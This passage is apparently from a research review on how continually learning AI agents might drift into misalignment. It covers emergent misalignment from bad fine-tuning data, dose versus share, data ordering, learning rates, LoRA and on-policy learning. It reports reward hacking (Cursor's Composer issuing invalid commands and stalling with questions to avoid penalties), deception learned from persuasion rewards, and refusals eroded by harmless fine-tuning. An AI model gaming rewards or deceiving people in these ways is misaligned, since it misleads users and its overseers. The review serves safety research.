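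The recipe and code experiments make the cue unusually reliable, since every fish recipe is poisoned and all the code is insecure. In an agent's real work, a client's files would probably lead to some bad examples and many good ones. The good examples would weaken the association between that context and bad behavior, perhaps enough to prevent conditional misalignment. The data would then resemble Wang and colleagues' mixtures of secure and insecure code, where the answer can't be predicted from the prompt, and some of the drift might be general rather than conditional.

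### Bad advice with chat data added

In Minder, Dumas and colleagues' *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), dilution did much less to reduce misalignment on ordinary questions. The paper mainly studies a side effect of narrow training. The team ran the same unrelated web text through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens. These differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added them to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, it wrote about baking even when the prompt was on another subject.

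Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces, and even one unrelated text for every ten training documents made a large difference. They therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models that have had broader training. This is a reason to doubt that drift rates from experiments with undiluted data apply to agents with varied work.

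An appendix compares models trained only on bad financial, medical or sports advice with models trained on the same kind of advice plus unrelated chat. Adding chat weakened the traces and slightly lowered the misalignment rate for some kinds of advice, but misalignment persisted in every case. The kind of advice mattered far more than whether the data included chat. The mixed models were also about as coherent as the others, so their misaligned answers weren't just garbled.

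The format of the bad data may be part of the reason that mixing in chat nearly eliminated misalignment on plain questions in one set of experiments and barely reduced it in the other. A model can easily tell insecure code from chat by its format, but it can't do the same with bad advice, which looks like chat. Format can't be the whole reason, though, because DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed aligned on plain questions after training on a mixture of bad security advice and chat.

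The strength of the bad data may matter more. Minder and colleagues used advice datasets known to produce especially strong misalignment, and Wang and colleagues also found bad advice more potent than insecure code. The models also differ, and some seem much more susceptible than others. The proportions may differ too, but the appendix doesn't give the ratio of chat to bad advice. Finally, the chat was added to the bad advice without replacing any of it, so the models may have seen as many bad examples as before.

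### Share and dose

That last difference exposes a gap in the evidence about continual learners. The *dose* is the number of bad examples a model trains on, and the *share* is their proportion of all its examples. In a dataset of $N$ examples with a share $p$, the dose is $pN$. Wang and colleagues fixed $N$ at 6,000, so every change in share also changed the dose:

| Share of bad examples | Dose |
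|---|---|
| 5% | 300 |
| 25% | 1,500 |
| 75% | 4,500 |

The health models became misaligned somewhere between the first two rows. The cause may have been the higher share of bad advice or just the larger amount of it. Share and amount rise together when all the mixtures are the same size, so neither this experiment nor any other with that design can separate their effects.

For an agent that keeps learning, the two explanations lead to very different forecasts. An agent with 1,000 experiences a day, 1% of them bad, will have met 1,500 bad examples by day 150. That is the same dose as in the 25% health mix, but the share of bad examples is still 1%. The agent could be misaligned by then if misalignment depends on dose, but it may never become misaligned if it depends on share.

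If drift saturates, both could be true at different times. Suppose each bad example adds an amount $a$ of drift and each harmless one removes a fraction $r$ of the drift that has built up. If $M$ is the drift after $n$ examples, then

$$\frac{dM}{dn} = pa - (1-p)\,rM$$

and, starting from zero,

$$M(n) = \frac{pa}{(1-p)\,r}\left(1 - e^{-(1-p)rn}\right)$$

Early in the run, $M$ is close to $a$ times the number of bad examples, so drift depends on that number. Later, $M$ levels off at $pa/((1-p)r)$, which depends on the share of bad examples and no longer on how long the agent has been running.

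The changeover depends on $r$, as two invented values show. If each harmless example removes one part in 2,000 of the drift, a run of 6,000 examples with 1% bad data gets about 95% of the way to the final level, and a short study would be a good guide to a long run. If each removes one part in 20,000, the same run gets only about 26% of the way, and the eventual drift would be almost four times what the study found. Inferring slow drift from mixed experience therefore requires an estimate of how much drift ordinary work removes.

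There may not be a single value of $r$, either. Dubiński and colleagues' chats seem to have corrected the models' behaviour in conversation but not in response to code-like prompts. For drift that depends on a cue, harmless examples without the cue might have an $r$ close to zero. Adding more of them would then lower the share of bad data without slowing the drift much. GPT-4o's rates of conditional misalignment differed little between 20% and 90% insecure code, which suggests that they level off, perhaps because the model has already learned the pattern rather than because the chats are correcting it.

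Another experiment by Minder and colleagues holds the dose fixed, although it measures belief in false facts instead of misalignment. They trained three small models on 40,000 documents containing the false facts and added up to 80,000 unrelated web texts, which lowered the share of false documents from 100% to 33%. The false beliefs weakened markedly in Llama 3.2 1B but much less in the other two models. In a separate test on one of those two, reducing the number of false documents also weakened the beliefs. Share and dose therefore both seem to matter, though how much varies between models. If misalignment behaves similarly, diluting a fixed number of bad examples would help somewhat, but less than removing them.

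The number of bad examples is a crude measure of dose. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's behaviour, to find which examples cause emergent misalignment. The examples identified as harmful are broadly similar across models, but the most influential ones vary between model families and sizes. Two agents built on different models could therefore drift at different rates from the same 1% of bad experiences, and a filter that removed the worst examples for one model might leave some of the worst for another.

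A longer version of the health experiment could test whether the number of bad examples or their share of the data better predicts the result. A set of 30,000 examples with 5% bad advice would contain 1,500 bad examples, as many as the original 25% mix. The number would be the better predictor if the resulting model resembled the one trained on 6,000 examples with 25% bad advice, and the share would be if it resembled the one trained on 6,000 with 5%. The test would need to include health-related versions of the questions as well as plain ones, since the answer could differ between general and conditional misalignment.

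## How concentrated an agent's working experience is

Fine-tuning software normally shuffles its data, so in a mixing experiment each batch has roughly the same share of bad examples as the whole dataset. An agent gets its examples in the order its work produces them. It might spend a week on one customer's billing system, and an hour of that week on a single bug. Its experience over a year could be varied, but each update would draw on only a narrow piece of it.

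Even the combined work of many agents is concentrated in one field. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) breaks down about a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface. Nearly half were software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. The sample counts single actions, so it overstates the share of jobs with many steps. One agent's work is probably narrower still. For example, an agent that a clinic sets up to book appointments will do little else. In a later study, Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If a separate copy of the agent learned from each user, each copy would learn from those hours of one person's projects.

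### One bad week in a year

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent learns from 1,000 experiences a day and updates its weights every night. For one week of the year, a client has it write fake product reviews, and all 7,000 of that week's experiences are bad. That is 1.9% of the year's 365,000 experiences. If the operator shuffled the whole year's data before training, each update would contain about 19 bad examples among 1,000. If the agent instead learns from the work in the order it arrives, seven consecutive updates contain only bad examples and the other 358 contain none. Together, those seven updates contain more bad examples than the entire insecure-code dataset.

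If drift only adds up, the order of the examples doesn't affect how far the agent has drifted by the end of the year. Order matters if harmless work removes drift, because the agent does no harmless work during the bad week. Suppose each harmless example removes one part in 2,000 of the accumulated drift. With shuffled data, drift levels off at about the amount 39 bad examples would cause. With ordered data, it peaks at the amount 7,000 would cause, about 180 times as much, and a week of harmless work then removes 97% of it. An operator who tested the agent once a quarter would probably miss the spike.

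Order matters even more if misalignment appears only above a threshold share. The overall share of 1.9% is far below the shares at which misalignment appeared on general questions in the mixing experiments, but the share during the bad week is 100%.

### Pooling many agents

Pooling experience from many agents dilutes one agent's bad week, much as shuffling dilutes it over time. If 100 such agents share one set of weights and their bad weeks fall at random, about two of them are having a bad week on a typical night. On roughly 99 nights in 100, at most 5% of the pooled update comes from agents having a bad week.

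This works less well if the agents tend to go wrong together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two agents' shares of bad examples on the same night. Then $m$ agents smooth the data only as well as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 100 agents are worth about 17 independent ones, and 10,000 are worth about 20. Adding more agents never gets past $1/\rho$, which is 20 here.

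Deployed models usually stay unchanged until the next release, but Cursor, a code editor company, already trains on pooled experience. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company updates its coding model, Composer. In each cycle, the team collects billions of tokens of use, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if the results are good, which can happen as often as every five hours. For its autocomplete model, Cursor has reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step.

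Two of Composer's faults show how agents trained under the same rules can go wrong in the same way. Cursor originally threw out any training example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward rule didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Both rules applied to every user's sessions, so pooling more users would not have diluted the bad incentives. Jackson and colleagues corrected both rules.

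Operators also have reasons to pool less experience across users. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a personal agent's weights from its users' replies and corrections. In simulations, the agent matched individual users' preferences after about ten sessions. An agent that adapts this quickly could also pick up bad habits from a few days of unusual work.

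### Deployment as a further training phase

The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that bad behavior could be more than an occasional accident, because some jobs would reward it all the time. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that encourage misconduct and add examples of good conduct. After release, nobody selects the agent's experience with alignment in mind. The essay therefore treats deployment as a new phase of training whose objective is to do the assigned job well, and predicts that the agent will become more like agents that do well on that objective.

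Most of the essay's examples come from human work. People whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time. Salespeople and negotiators often get better at manipulating others, and people who are rewarded for engagement may come to prefer what grabs attention over what is true. Its one example from existing research is a simulated student in the OpenClaw-RL experiments who wants homework help that doesn't look AI-written.

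El and Zou (2025) found some experimental support for this in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. The figures describe behavior in the tasks themselves, so they are evidence that such jobs produce bad examples, but not that the models became misaligned in general.

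One objection is that most work rewards honest competence. Users react badly to code that doesn't run, however persuasively the agent describes it. In Cursor's comparison of versions, training on user reactions made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to survive in the codebase and dissatisfied replies 3.13% less common. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, and that each attempt to cheat them works like a bug report. This seems right for coding, where users soon find out whether the code works. It is much less convincing for sales or political persuasion, because people who don't know they've been deceived don't complain.

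Developers could also filter or limit the updates. The essay suggests holding back each update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on, and giving the agent a little training in good character each day before redeploying it. Its authors think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents whose weights can change without limit, though they worry that competition from open models could lead companies to do so. Filtering only helps if the monitor can detect bad work, and an honest-looking sales pitch may be hard to judge without knowing the facts about the product.

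Operators have economic reasons both to update an agent's weights and to avoid doing so. *Learning on the Job* (2026) proposes agents that learn through memory alone, partly because every weight update needs a new round of safety evaluation. A model that changes every five hours would need nearly five rounds a day. *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, in effect argues that an operator who ignores the feedback an agent receives gives up performance indefinitely.

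### Human-written bad data

In most emergent misalignment experiments, a language model wrote the bad data to order. Ordinary bad experience might be much less potent.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this with text from the web. They found internal features that cause misaligned answers in four open models, then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most strongly. Many of these documents were about villains, domination or manipulation. They selected 1,000 documents for each of three features and had a language model write a user prompt for each document.

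They then trained models on two versions of this material. In one, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the human author's content, tone and meaning. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

| Training data | Highest misalignment rate | Incoherent answers in that run |
|---|---|---|
| Tidied human documents | 4.6% | 32% |
| New question-and-answer pairs | 10.8% | 5% |

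The human documents thus made the models incoherent before they made them misaligned, while the synthetic pairs led to misaligned answers that were still fluent. Even the pairs caused much less misalignment than deliberately harmful advice, which gave rates of 17% to 35% in the same models.

To test whether subject matter made a difference, Vetter and colleagues also made synthetic pairs from randomly chosen documents. At the highest learning rate, these gave Gemma 3 27B a misalignment rate of 4.0%, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the selected documents. Dark content therefore adds to the effect, but some of the effect comes from the way the pairs are written. Putting a prompt before a text isn't enough to produce it, since the tidied documents also followed a user prompt. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the structure of the answers or the model's phrasing is responsible.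 *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives some support to structure as the cause, because changing the format of the prompts but not their content greatly altered how much misalignment a dataset caused.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found something similar with human mistakes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code, about 5,000 poor answers to math questions and 1,876 flawed question-and-answer pairs. Misaligned answers appeared within five to ten training steps, but so did incoherent ones, and the misalignment rate stayed below 1% among models with little incoherence. Good human data had nearly the same effect as bad, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, both incoherence and misalignment fell. They conclude that this is probably a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, though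 they don't rule out that more malicious human data could cause emergent misalignment.

These results are less reassuring for a working agent than they look, because an agent would learn mostly from its own answers to requests, which are closer in form to the synthetic pairs than to the web documents. But its mistakes would mostly be honest, like those in the poor math answers, and not consistently harmful like data written to be bad. The existing comparisons change both who wrote the data and how it is bad. Training a model on its own unprompted mistakes would help separate the two effects.

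### Harmless work and lost refusals

Training on harmless data can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. In the comparison by Bach and colleagues, the damage depended on which examples the model trained on. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment by He and co-authors, who looked for harmless examples that change the model's weights in the same direction as harmful ones do. After training on 100 of these, a model complied with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after 100 random examples. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless examples by how far they shift a model's internal representations towards compliance, and likewise finds that the 1,000 highest-ranked do much more damage than the 1,000 lowest-ranked. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that a toxicity filter is little help against such examples because they contain nothing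 toxic.

Bach and colleagues find that the training examples with the largest effect on the model are often those with very short answers, such as classification tasks. An aligned chat model tends to answer at length, so training it to give a one-word answer requires a large change. An agent that spent a week sorting support tickets into categories could therefore lose more of its tendency to refuse harmful requests than one that spent the week writing reports.

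They also trained models on four tasks in sequence, which is closer to an agent's working experience than a single run on shuffled data. Averaged over the stages, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 36.7% of harmful requests after ordinary training. The rate was 31.1% when the team trained on a random subset of the examples and 10.2% when they chose examples with a moderate pull. Limiting the size of each update lowered the rate only to 31.2%. Selecting examples increased the compute needed for training by about 51%.

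Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, doubt that the choice of examples is the main cause. In their experiments, training on 100 harmless examples raised compliance from almost nothing to as much as 85.7%, and random examples did about as much damage as examples chosen for having the strongest or weakest conflict with safety. The disagreement may come from differences in models and training settings. If Guo and colleagues are right in general, an operator can't rely on filtering training examples to protect refusals.

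In their account, the signal for refusal still grows as a harmful request passes through the fine-tuned model's layers, but a stronger signal for compliance now overrides it near the output. Training on a few safety examples restores the refusals, and starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halves the compliance rate without any training. The model still seems to recognize harmful requests, so fine-tuning has reduced its refusals rather than given it bad aims.

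Wang and colleagues provide evidence that harmless work can amplify faults an agent already has without giving it new ones. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse requests. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as recommending suicide to vulnerable users. Training it on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, about as much as it did the ordinary version. Training it on harmless human data raised its rate of misaligned answers up to threefold, but mostly in the areas where it already misbehaved.

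An agent may also lose its refusals much sooner than its good aims. In the health mixtures, 1,500 bad examples in 6,000 were needed to produce misalignment on general questions, while in Guo and colleagues' worst cases 100 harmless examples undid most refusals. An agent with 1,000 experiences a day would have 100 in under two and a half hours, but it would lose its refusals that quickly only if its operator trained it as intensively as the experimenters did.

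## Learning rate, number of steps and which weights change

An operator who planned to update an agent for years would probably choose a much lower learning rate than the emergent misalignment experiments used, and the agent would then drift more slowly. Whether it would drift less in total depends on what causes the drift.

### A tenth of the rate for ten times as long

Each training step changes the weights by $-\eta g_t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on that step's batch. After $T$ steps,

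$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

If every gradient is the same vector $g$, this becomes $\theta_0 - \eta T g$, and only the product $\eta T$ matters. A run of 1,000 steps at a rate of $10^{-4}$ ends at the same point as a run of 10,000 steps at $10^{-5}$. Real gradients change as the weights move, but if they change smoothly and both rates are small enough, the two runs follow nearly the same path at different speeds.

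A low learning rate therefore delays this kind of drift but doesn't prevent it. An agent that would reach some level of misalignment in 60 days reaches it in 600 at a tenth of the rate. The operator has ten times as long to notice, which is a large benefit, but the agent also learns its job ten times more slowly, so drift per unit of skill gained stays the same.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) relies on the same arithmetic. In its one-epoch runs, the learning rate falls steadily from $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to zero. Its longer runs use a constant rate of half the starting value, chosen so that the first epoch would move the weights about as far as in the one-epoch runs. The method, which penalizes changes in selected internal features, prevented misalignment fairly well for one epoch, but misalignment came back with continued training.

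Some evidence also exists on whether successive steps point the same way. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on insecure code and, separately, on the same code with an educational framing. For each of 75 groups of unrelated prompts, Nadaf calculated how strongly the first step favoured a misaligned answer over an aligned one. This measure predicted which prompts would shift most during training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, even at step 375.

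The direction thus seems to persist, but the shift doesn't grow in proportion to the number of steps. The slope relating predicted to actual shift was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375. At a constant rate of change, the slope would have grown about nineteenfold, so most of the movement probably came early. The direction also isn't specific to bad data, because a first step on harmless chat favoured misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did.

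### When the two runs end up in different places

Batches differ by chance, so each gradient has a random part as well as a consistent part. Over $T$ steps, random parts of typical length $\sigma$ move the weights by about

$$\eta\sigma\sqrt{T} = \sigma\sqrt{\eta\,(\eta T)}$$

Cutting the learning rate $\eta$ to a tenth while holding $\eta T$ fixed makes the random displacement about 3.2 times smaller but leaves the consistent part unchanged. For example, if something in the agent's work always pushes it towards flattery, that push has the same total effect at the lower rate.

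Large steps can also do damage of their own. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each at a range of constant learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. Models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the original model's. The rotation from a single step grows in proportion to the step's length, but the reduction in loss grows more slowly. If a step ten times as long lowered the loss only five times as much, a run with the longer steps would rotate the representations twice as far to reach the same loss.

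This extra damage should fade once the steps are small enough. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained tiny models on English and then on Spanish, stopping every run at the same Spanish loss. Lower learning rates in the Spanish stage led to less forgetting of English, but with diminishing returns. Both studies measured abilities, not values.

Sometimes the data pushes the weights in opposing directions. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the gradient for preserving safety conflicts with the gradient for improving performance on the new task. If an agent's training includes both, its weights settle where the two gradients balance, and more steps don't move them further on average. The learning rate scales both gradients equally, so it affects how soon the weights reach that point but not its location.

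Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can also make drift level off. With LoRA it shrinks only the added weights, which pulls the model back towards its original state. (With full fine-tuning, ordinary weight decay pulls towards zero, and that is not where the aligned model was.) If a constant push $g$ adds $\eta g$ of drift per step and the pull removes a small fraction $c$ of what has built up, drift settles at about

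$$d^{*} = \frac{\eta g}{c}$$

Training software commonly sets $c = \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The learning rate then cancels, and the final drift is $g/\lambda$. But an operator could blend in a fixed fraction of the original weights at each step, whatever the learning rate. In that case, a tenth of the learning rate gives a tenth of the final drift, so a lower rate reduces the drift as well as slowing it.

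Finally, steps shrink when the loss is already low. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so a token at 99% pushes a fiftieth as hard as one at 50%. Once a model fits its data, ten times as many steps may hardly move it. An agent's data keeps changing, though, and unfamiliar work raises the loss again. (Adam, a widely used refinement of the update rule, also rescales the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't always mean a small step.)

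### Misalignment at equal training loss

If high learning rates caused emergent misalignment, a better schedule should let a model learn the same bad data without becoming broadly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. In some runs, the rate warmed up for 5, 30 or 80 of about 300 steps, then fell along a cosine curve, with or without restarts. In others, it rose and fell in cycles.

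They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. On 24 of the original study's questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was 16 to 17 points out of 100. This was mostly noise, and it shrank to about 4 points with 200 general questions and about 2 with 320 questions about harmful subjects. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at similar or lower training loss. Training loss predicted alignment well, with a correlation of up to 0.84 on the larger sets.

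This fits the view that misalignment depends on how much the model has learned from the bad data, not on how the steps were spaced. But the test was narrow. The training losses mostly converged despite the different schedules, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that they may not have found meaningfully different solutions. They tested only LoRA, and no run used a tenth of the learning rate for ten times as long.

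### Refusals lost through poor settings

For harmless data, the settings seem to matter much more. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimization choices often cause the loss of refusals that other researchers attribute to fine-tuning itself. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,000 harmless instructions, and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update. When a setting slowed learning, they compensated by training for more epochs.

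With the usual settings, the model complied with 16.0% of harmful requests. With the best settings it complied with 4.6% and was about as useful on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following. In a comparison of two rates, the lower one cut compliance from 15.6% to 8.6%. At the higher rate, compliance rose early and stayed high however long training continued. (A reply counted as a refusal if it contained certain keywords, which is a crude measure.)

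Their own results show that the data matters too. Training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction set, led to no compliance, while training on about 50,000 examples from Alpaca led to 18.5% compliance.

The settings probably matter so much here and so little for Zhang and colleagues because of what the training data rewards. Risky financial advice rewards bad answers directly, so any model that fits the data learns to give them. Harmless instructions don't reward complying with dangerous requests, so the lost refusals are a side effect that smaller training steps can partly avoid. An operator who lowers the learning rate should therefore expect less accidental damage, but not much protection from bad behaviour that the agent's work rewards.

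*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds a critical learning rate above which earlier abilities collapse. Most of the loss is on tests that require written answers, including two safety tests. Below that rate, small batches caused no extra forgetting, which conflicts with Kim and colleagues' preference for large ones. Both results may hold if small batches do harm mainly when the rate is already too high. The same study finds that three epochs at a low rate produce smaller new-task gains than two epochs at a higher one. This is consistent with the argument about $\eta T$, because 1.5 times as many steps can't make up for a rate several times lower.

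An operator could also vary the learning rate from batch to batch. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) sets it in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the loss on the current batch, so a batch with four times the loss gets half the rate. This reduced forgetting by 93% on average, with similar accuracy on the new task. For a working agent, it would lower the rate when work is unfamiliar, but it would also set a relatively high rate for batches that reflect the agent's existing habits, which is undesirable if any of those habits are bad.

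Kim and colleagues reduced compliance further, to about 3%, by keeping a running average of the weights:

$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

Averaging smooths out noise, but the average lags behind the current weights (Block and Zhang, 2025, *EMA Without the Lag*). If the weights move steadily, the lag is $\beta/(1-\beta)$ steps, which is 99 steps for $\beta = 0.99$. That lag could account for part of the safety retained in a short run, but it makes no difference for an agent that learns for years.

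### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The choice of which weights to train can matter even when the data is identical. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples, using either LoRA at rank 32 or full fine-tuning. On the eight usual questions, 3.4% of the LoRA model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. The difference appeared with four random seeds. A poorly chosen learning rate doesn't explain it, because at most 1.6% of the fully fine-tuned model's coherent prose answers were misaligned under any combination of three learning rates and one to three epochs.

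In a separate series of LoRA runs, the misalignment rate fell as the rank, and therefore the number of trainable weights, increased. It was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute it to a misaligned persona like the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. They computed a "persona direction" by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. LoRA moved the model's representations towards this direction, most strongly at rank 1, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. They think a low-rank update has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training strengthens the existing persona instead, whereas full fine-tuning can build the separate mechanism.

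They also tested whether full fine-tuning avoids misalignment because its update is too big, by penalizing the squared distance from the starting weights. Misalignment stayed near zero at every penalty strength. The strongest penalty reduced insecure code from 9.9% of answers to none, so it limited the unwanted change only by preventing the training from working. They ran each strength only once, and there was hardly any broad misalignment for the penalty to reduce.

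Full fine-tuning can also cause misalignment. When the same team fully fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice. Wang and colleagues also used full fine-tuning to produce their misaligned versions of GPT-4o, including those trained on insecure code. The advantage of full fine-tuning on insecure code may be specific to the first team's model family, and even within that family the peak at low rank disappeared in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

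Full fine-tuning may also have confined the misalignment to code-like prompts, as diluting the training data with chat did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. If so, the eight questions would not detect it.

LoRA costs less than full fine-tuning, particularly for an operator who wants a separate version of an agent for each customer. If the result holds more widely, agents personalized with LoRA would be more likely than fully fine-tuned ones to become broadly misaligned after bad experience in a narrow area.

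### A separate memory table

An operator could also leave the main network unchanged and store new learning elsewhere. Wu (2026) tested this in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, using a Qwen model with 125 billion ordinary weights and an *N-gram memory*, a table of 320 million rows of numbers. At each token, the model uses the last two or three tokens to look up 16 rows and adds what it finds to its internal representation.

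Wu taught the model seven tasks in a row, each on how words change form in a different language, including Northern Sami and Amharic. Each task had 5,000 examples and 125 training steps. One version updated only the table rows that the current task used, another kept training a single shared LoRA adapter, and a third trained a new adapter for each task and then merged it into the main weights.

After every task, Wu gave the model 128 math problems and 64 coding problems that had nothing to do with the training, and measured how far its internal representations of them had moved from the original model's. The figures for math, as a percentage of the original representation's size, are:

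| After task | N-gram table | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 46% | 45% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 52% |
| 5 | 26% | 67% | 76% |
| 7 | 26% | 97% | 64% |

With the table, the change levelled off at about 25% after the first task. With both LoRA versions it kept growing, though not steadily. On code, the final change was 15% with the table and 39% and 35% with the two LoRA versions.

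The table version kept changing after the first task, but its later updates mostly undid one another on these problems. If its seven changes had pointed in unrelated directions, as in a random walk, they would have added up to about 69%, which is more than it actually moved. Shared and merged LoRA also moved less than their corresponding figures of 130% and 101%, so their changes partly cancelled too. All three moved much less than they would have if every change had pointed in the same direction.

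We can expect less drift with a table because the model processes a text exactly as before if training hasn't changed any row the text uses. Training on all seven tasks changed only 0.21% of the rows. An agent that works for years would change many more, and ordinary text would use changed rows more often, so the level might not stay at 25%.

Part of the difference may also come from the table version learning less. On the Northern Sami task, it got 13 of 64 test words right, against 31 or 32 for LoRA. It trained far fewer parameters, and by one measure it forgot its learned tasks as badly as shared LoRA did. The main results come from one random seed and one task order, though a differently configured run on Llama-3-8B ranked the three methods the same way.

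A change in representation doesn't necessarily make a model worse. The original model solved 55% of the math problems. After seven tasks, merged LoRA solved 73% and shared LoRA only 25%, largely because of changes in how the models formatted and ended their answers. The table version solved 53%.

More importantly for value drift, Wu's inputs tested capabilities. None required the model to refuse a harmful request, admit a mistake or advise someone in trouble. The model's representation of math problems could stay stable while any of these behaviors changed a lot.

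A table might even make misalignment more conditional, because the model looks up rows by exact sequences of tokens. If an agent learned to mislead one client's customers, the change could be in rows that the model looks up only when it sees that client's usual phrases, and a tester who used other words might never trigger the behavior. But an operator can see which rows have changed and restore the old ones.

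## Learning from one's own outputs

In the insecure-code experiment, GPT-4o was trained on answers that it would almost never have written itself. Researchers call training *off-policy* when the outputs come from another source, and *on-policy* when the model has just produced them. A working agent would probably do much of its learning on-policy. For example, it might write a program, run the tests and receive an update that makes its successful attempts more likely.

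On-policy training can directly reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. If an agent never offers a supplier a bribe, no grader can reward it for offering one. Rewards for other behaviour could still make the agent more willing to offer bribes as a side effect.

### How quickly rare behaviour grows

Suppose a model answers a request badly with probability $p$ and well otherwise, and a single adjustable number $z$ sets this probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training on supplied bad answers raises $z$ fastest when bad answers are rare, because the model then fits the data worst. If a grader instead rewards the model's own bad answers, the model first has to produce one, which adds a factor of $p$:

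$$\text{supplied answers:}\quad \frac{dz}{dt} = 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{own answers:}\quad \frac{dz}{dt} = p\,(1-p)$$

Solving these equations gives the time until half of the answers are bad, in arbitrary units:

| Bad answers at the start | Supplied answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 |

On-policy drift is much slower here, and it depends far more on where the model starts. Making bad answers ten times rarer at the start adds about 40% to the time when the answers are supplied, but multiplies it by about nine when they are the model's own. (On-policy growth also feeds on itself, because a behaviour that becomes more common supplies more examples of itself.)

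Algorithms used in practice weaken this dependence. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method in most of the experiments below, has the model answer each request several times and scores each answer relative to the others in its group. The usual rescaling of these scores gives rare successes more weight, which reduces the ninefold difference in the toy model to about threefold. But the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. With groups of five, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers appears in only about one group in 200.

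### Less forgetting with reinforcement learning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised and reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on math problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the models received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

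The team trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal skill on the new task. To measure forgetting, they gave the language models six general tests, including tests of knowledge, coding and truthfulness, and had the robot model open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning left the earlier abilities nearly unchanged, but supervised training weakened them, most sharply in math, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses in other abilities.

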